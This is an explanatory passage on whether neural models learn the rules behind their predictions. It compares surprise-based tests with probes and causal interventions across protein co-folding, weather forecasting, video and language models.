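Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. They do this well under normal conditions. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* cites a benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their true position.

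In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether co-folding models have learned why a ligand binds. They changed the binding site or the ligand so that the two should no longer fit together. In some cases the site no longer had room for the ligand, and in others the electric charges of the site and ligand were a poor match. A model that had learned the physics should have moved the ligand elsewhere. The models sometimes shifted it partly, but they tended to keep the original arrangement even after large changes. They may have matched the protein to similar structures in their training data and put the ligand where it usually goes.

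This tests the models' response, and their output format provides few ways to indicate that something is wrong. A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, even if it binds nowhere, and the old site may be the least bad option. That doesn't justify structures in which atoms overlap, but it does make the ligand's position alone an incomplete measure. Co-folding models also estimate their own confidence, which is closer to a surprise score. If a model kept the ligand in place but its confidence fell sharply, it would have detected the change without correctly predicting the effect on binding.

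### Heating the tropics

A similar test of a weather model had the opposite result. Pangu-Weather is a neural network from Huawei that learned to forecast from records of past weather, without being given the equations of atmospheric physics. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic experiments on it that do not resemble its training data. They held average weather conditions steady, added a local disturbance, and tracked how fast its effects spread and what shape they took.

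In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam added a constant source of heat in the tropics. Theory predicts a particular pattern of winds and pressure around the heating, called the Matsuno–Gill response, and large waves that travel towards the poles. Pangu-Weather produced both. They judged its behaviour physically realistic in all four experiments and suggest using it to try out ideas before running computationally demanding physics-based simulations.

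The researchers could not have computed a surprise score here, because no real weather followed from these invented conditions to compare with the forecast. They could judge the response only because theory gives the right answer. The model may simply have learned what usually follows periods of unusual tropical heating, such as El Niño, since past weather includes many of them. Even so, its predictions carried over to starting conditions it had never seen, unlike those of the co-folding models. The forecast agrees with theory mainly in the pattern of the response, which a model could get right without having learned the underlying equations.

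Differences in the training data may explain why the two tests had such different results. Weather records cover the full range from weak to strong heating, along with the consequences of each. Databases of molecular structures mostly contain ligands that bind, so a co-folding model is trained on few examples of ligands that don't fit. Researchers could check this explanation by adding proteins with damaged binding sites to the training data, then testing the model on a different kind of protein.

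## Do measurements inside the model agree with its surprise?

A violation-of-expectation test measures only a model's predictions, so it can't show which internal activity produced them. Researchers can study that activity, usually by training a probe on it to distinguish inputs that follow a rule from inputs that break it. The probe and the surprise score don't always agree. Each can detect the broken rule or miss it, so there are four possible results.

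| | Surprise rises | Surprise does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects the violation | The model may have learned the rule and use it to predict | The model may encode the violation without using it, or other errors may hide its effect on the score |
| Probe detects nothing | A surface regularity may have raised the surprise, or the probe may be too simple or in the wrong layer | The model has probably not learned the rule, unless both tests are too weak |

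The top left result is the most favourable to the model, but it isn't proof, because the probe might detect that a ball is missing while the surprise comes from a change in image noise. The top right result occurs in practice. Hristov and colleagues found a little information in V-JEPA 2 about whether an event was possible (58% accuracy), but the model's prediction error ranked events on a solid platform in the wrong order.

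### Information that a model never uses

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* shows with a tiny network how a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the output. The 2021 paper's network adds three numbers, i, j and k, using three internal units:

unit 1 = i + j

unit 2 = i + j + k

unit 3 = k

output = 0 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2 + 0 × unit 3

If the numbers are 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from unit 1, but if a researcher sets that unit to 100, the output is still 9. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

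Large networks can also carry "leftover" information that later layers never access, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed information that a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how important the information is to the model's task. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), researchers could often read from the activity of Qwen3 14B which broader category a concept belongs to, but the directions they had identified gave them only weak control over the model's word predictions.

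With enough labelled examples, a powerful probe could also learn to detect that a ball vanished without relying on anything the model has learned, because the video's pixels already contain that information. Simple probes reduce this risk, but they can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

### A third of the way through V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Sonia Joseph and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to tell possible from impossible IntPhys clips. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, then rose sharply about a third of the way through the network, to between 85% and 95% in all three sizes of the model. The researchers call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell again towards the output.

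They also trained probes on other tasks to check whether everything becomes readable at that depth. The probe for detecting shuffled frames showed the same kind of jump, but those for counting objects, recognising photographs and classifying actions did not. The zone therefore seems to be related to how frames fit together over time.

In clips of a simulated ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers but its direction of motion only from the zone onwards. The activity that encoded direction overlapped with the activity that encoded whether an event was possible no more than chance would predict. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has separate representations for separate tasks, whereas a model that worked like a physics simulator might use the same representation of direction to judge whether an event was possible.

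They also intervened on attention, the mechanism that lets a network combine information from different parts of its input. When they blocked attention between nearby moments within the zone, the accuracy of the possibility probe fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. This is causal evidence that attention between nearby moments helps produce the information the probe reads, but it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses that information to predict.

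A probe trained on labelled IntPhys clips could also learn to detect an editing artifact, because each impossible clip in the original set contains a join where the image noise changes. The join is a break between frames, like those in a shuffled video, which might explain why both tasks become easier at the same depth. Running the probes on the corrected clips would show how much of the jump remains. The findings about speed and direction don't have this problem because they come from different clips.

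To measure surprise at each layer, Joseph and colleagues had to train a new predictor from scratch for each one. They found that surprise from the middle layers separated the clips better than surprise from the final layers. Even surprise from the first layer separated them well, although the probes had found almost nothing there, and Joseph and colleagues think the new predictor was doing some of the learning. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a predictor can learn from each layer than of what the original model had learned.

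### Changing the activity and asking the probe

A causal intervention is only as informative as the output that researchers measure afterwards. In Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, the output is the probe's own answer. Alam trained a linear probe to recognise impossible IntPhys clips from the activity h in the sixth of VideoMAE's 12 layers. If w is the list of the probe's weights and b a constant, the probe's score is

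score = w · h + b

Alam then added the probe's own direction to the activity, multiplied by a strength α:

new score = w · (h + α w/‖w‖) + b = old score + α‖w‖

The score has to rise when α is positive and fall when α is negative. At α = 5, the probe classified every clip as impossible, and at α = −5 it classified every clip as possible. The same thing would happen with a probe trained on meaningless labels, so these results don't support Alam's conclusion that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered directly.

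Alam also reports that changing any layer after the sixth had no effect, and infers that physics is represented only in the sixth layer and earlier ones. However, the probe reads the sixth layer, which later layers can't influence. To show that the direction affects VideoMAE's predictions, a researcher would have to change the activity and measure those predictions.

### Different probes, different rankings

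The choice of probe can also change which model appears to know more. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, tested several kinds of probe at four depths. On IntPhys 2, they counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones. A probe that guessed would succeed with probability

2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 17%

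The table gives the percentage of scenes correct at each model's best layer. The linear probe receives the average activity over the whole clip, while the attentive probe can combine activity from different places and times.

| Model | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LTX-Video, a video generator | 49.7 | 48.4 |

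VideoMAE ranks last with the linear probe and first with the attentive one. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were only 51 test scenes, and V-JEPA 2's attentive score had a standard deviation of 12 points across three training runs. But all the scores are well above 17%, even though the surprise scores of V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 on IntPhys 2 were close to chance.

Hristov and colleagues, by contrast, found no readable information in VideoMAEv2 about whether IntPhys 2 clips were physically possible. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Punzo and colleagues compared clips within a scene, so differences between scenes largely cancelled out. Hristov and colleagues classified clips from all scenes using a single cutoff.

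As a control, Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probes with shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to between 8% and 20%. So the probes' flexibility alone can't explain their success. The control doesn't rule out the possibility that the probes use surface regularities, though, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between those regularities and the right answer.

Shuffling the frames is a better check on whether a probe relies on the sequence of events. It lowered the attentive-probe scores of most models by 16 to 27 points but left V-JEPA 2.1's score unchanged, so its probe must have used something that doesn't depend on frame order. Punzo and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to what a probe can read from the models, and don't claim that the models use that information.

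### Detecting violations with still-image models

A score can also identify impossible videos without coming from a model that has learned to predict video. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns a frame into a list of numbers, z, so a video becomes a path through the network's representation space. The researchers measured how irregular the path is, for example from the angle between successive steps:

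step at t = z(t + 1) − z(t)

turning angle at t = angle between step t and step t + 1

Other measures include how much the step size varies and how well a linear formula predicts the next point. In each matched pair, the method picks the video with the more irregular path as the impossible one. With the four networks combined, it got 98.3% of pairs right on LikePhys and 93.3% on IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 was near chance.

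The researchers call the link between geometry and plausibility "purely statistical" and don't argue that the networks represent physics. An image network processes each frame separately, so it keeps no information about an object once a screen hides it. Its high score on IntPhys 2 suggests that the possible and impossible clips differ in how smoothly their images change, a difference that the simpler colour and motion statistics of Hristov and colleagues missed. If a future video model scores 90% on these clips, that alone won't be good evidence that it has learned physics.

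The team also compared one network's step sizes with brain activity that reflects how many objects a person is keeping in mind. Both rose when one object went behind a screen and two came out, and both fell when two went in and one came out. A measure that falls when an object vanishes seems to follow the number of visible objects rather than impossibility, though Internò and colleagues present the result as agreement with human perception of violations. While the objects were hidden, the difference in brain activity persisted, but the difference in the network's step sizes nearly disappeared.

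The method is still useful for choosing among generated videos. It raised MAGI-1's score on PhysicsIQ from 50.0 to 64.5, a larger gain than the team got using V-JEPA 2's surprise. Choosing better videos therefore doesn't show that the score used to choose them measures learned physics.

### Internal directions for impossible events

In language models, internal measurements can make a model look better informed than its surprisal does. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for a direction in a model's activity that separates possible from impossible events. They used the sentences from Hu and colleagues about baking a cake in an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh, and recorded the activity at the full stop:

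direction = average of (activity for improbable sentence − activity for impossible sentence)

To compare two new sentences, they multiplied the model's activity for each sentence by this direction and took the one with the higher result to describe the more possible event. They made directions for the other pairs of categories in the same way, then tested them on sentences from other experiments.

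In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability on every pair of categories. The clearest difference came from sentences like "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", where the impossible ending is related to the context and the possible one, "traveler", is not. Michaelov and colleagues had found that models usually give the impossible ending a higher probability in such cases. The directions reliably separated the possible and impossible versions of these sentences. In smaller models, probability was sometimes better.

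The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers used labelled examples to find the directions, while sentence probability requires none. The directions may also capture more than possibility. The direction that separates improbable from impossible events also correlated with people's ratings of how grammatical a sentence was and how easy it was to imagine.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. These examples are from Gemma 2 9B.

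| "Someone is about to ..." | Estimate from internal directions | Estimate from probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Probability is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it provides only one number per sentence, while the researchers used three internal directions. Probability also depends on how often people mention cleaning clouds or roads. Even so, the directions gave sensible estimates for single sentences, without a matched sentence for comparison.

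To test whether the directions can affect a model's output, Lepori and colleagues added them to the internal activity of two models as the models generated text. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the direction for impossible events added, its continuations included "new song" and "video game". This is preliminary evidence that the directions can influence predictions. The test used only 30 sentence beginnings. It also compared the results only with unmodified text, so it isn't clear whether a random change of the same size would have produced odd continuations too.

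### Swapping activity between matched sentences

In a more controlled intervention, the researcher runs a model on two matched sentences, copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the next-word prediction changes accordingly. If activity from "The key to the cabinet" makes "is" more likely after "The keys to the cabinet", that activity helps determine subject-verb agreement.

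Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, did this one neuron at a time in GPT-2 and two other transformers. They measured the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right verb's, and how much it changed:

effect = ratio after the change / ratio before − 1

Suppose "is" has a probability of 0.05 and "are" has a probability of 0.20, a ratio of 0.25. If changing one neuron raises the ratio to 0.30, a 20% increase, the neuron's effect is 0.2. The effects were close to zero when GPT-2 had random weights instead of trained ones, so nearly all of the effect in the trained model came from training.

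GPT-2 appeared to have two mechanisms for agreement. When the verb came directly after its subject, the effects grew towards the final layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and then disappeared. XLNet, which had learned from sentences in many different word orders, showed the same pattern in both cases. A surprisal test could show correct agreement in both cases without revealing this difference between the models. Testers also have a reason to put words between the subject and the verb, since success when the two are adjacent may depend on a different mechanism.

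Changing single neurons can miss information that a model spreads across many of them. Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald avoided this problem in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. They searched for a direction, a, along which swapping activity would change a prediction. If b is the activity for the sentence they change, s the activity for the other sentence and a has length one, then

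new activity = b + ((s − b) · a) a

The swap replaces b's component along the direction a with the value from s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The researchers trained this direction on sentence pairs such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". The aim was for the swap to change the prediction from "him" to a full stop. They then tried it on clefts, swapping activity between "It was the boy that the man liked" and "It was clear that the man liked".

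The researchers tested seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Directions learned from some constructions also worked on others that weren't used to find them. One control used subject-verb agreement, and another used ordinary verbs with the same possible next words, "him" and a full stop. The directions transferred much more weakly to both controls, so a general tendency to make one of those words more likely can't explain the result.

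The shared mechanism isn't fully abstract. Transfer was weaker between sentences about people and sentences about things, a distinction that grammatical theories don't usually treat as important for fillers and gaps. It was also weak between main and embedded clauses. Mechanisms from frequent constructions tended to transfer to rarer ones, but they transferred little to topicalised sentences.

Katherine Howitt and colleagues had found that training LSTMs on one of these constructions didn't improve their performance on the others. The Pythia models are much larger transformers, so the shared structure in them doesn't show that the LSTMs had any. It does show that a model can share part of a mechanism across constructions, which measuring surprisal on each construction separately can't establish.

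### When surprise and internal evidence disagree

Measurements inside a model can reveal information that its predictions don't reflect. If a direction inside the model separates a microscope that funds research from a traveler who does, the model has some information about which event is possible. Its predictions may depend more on word association. The taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues studied was similar. It contained an accurate map but sometimes failed to track its position.

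Internal evidence can also cast doubt on whether a model has learned what its surprise suggests. Suppose a video model's surprise rises when a hidden ball fails to reappear. If a researcher removes the activity that encodes the ball and the surprise stays just as high, something else probably caused it.

Measurements inside the model still have to explain its predictions, though. A tester chooses the labels for a probe, and a large network may contain readable information about many things that it never uses. A representation that changes no prediction doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Information that has no effect on surprise in one test may still affect another task, or the model's answer to a direct question. That is a reason to test more kinds of behaviour, and a successful probe is not a substitute for those tests.

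For video, the most informative experiment would combine the two kinds of measurement, as Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald did for language. A researcher could run the model on one clip in which a single ball rolls behind a screen and another in which two do, then copy the activity that encodes the number of balls from the second run into the first. If the model uses that activity to predict, its surprise should fall when the screen drops to reveal two balls and rise when it reveals one.
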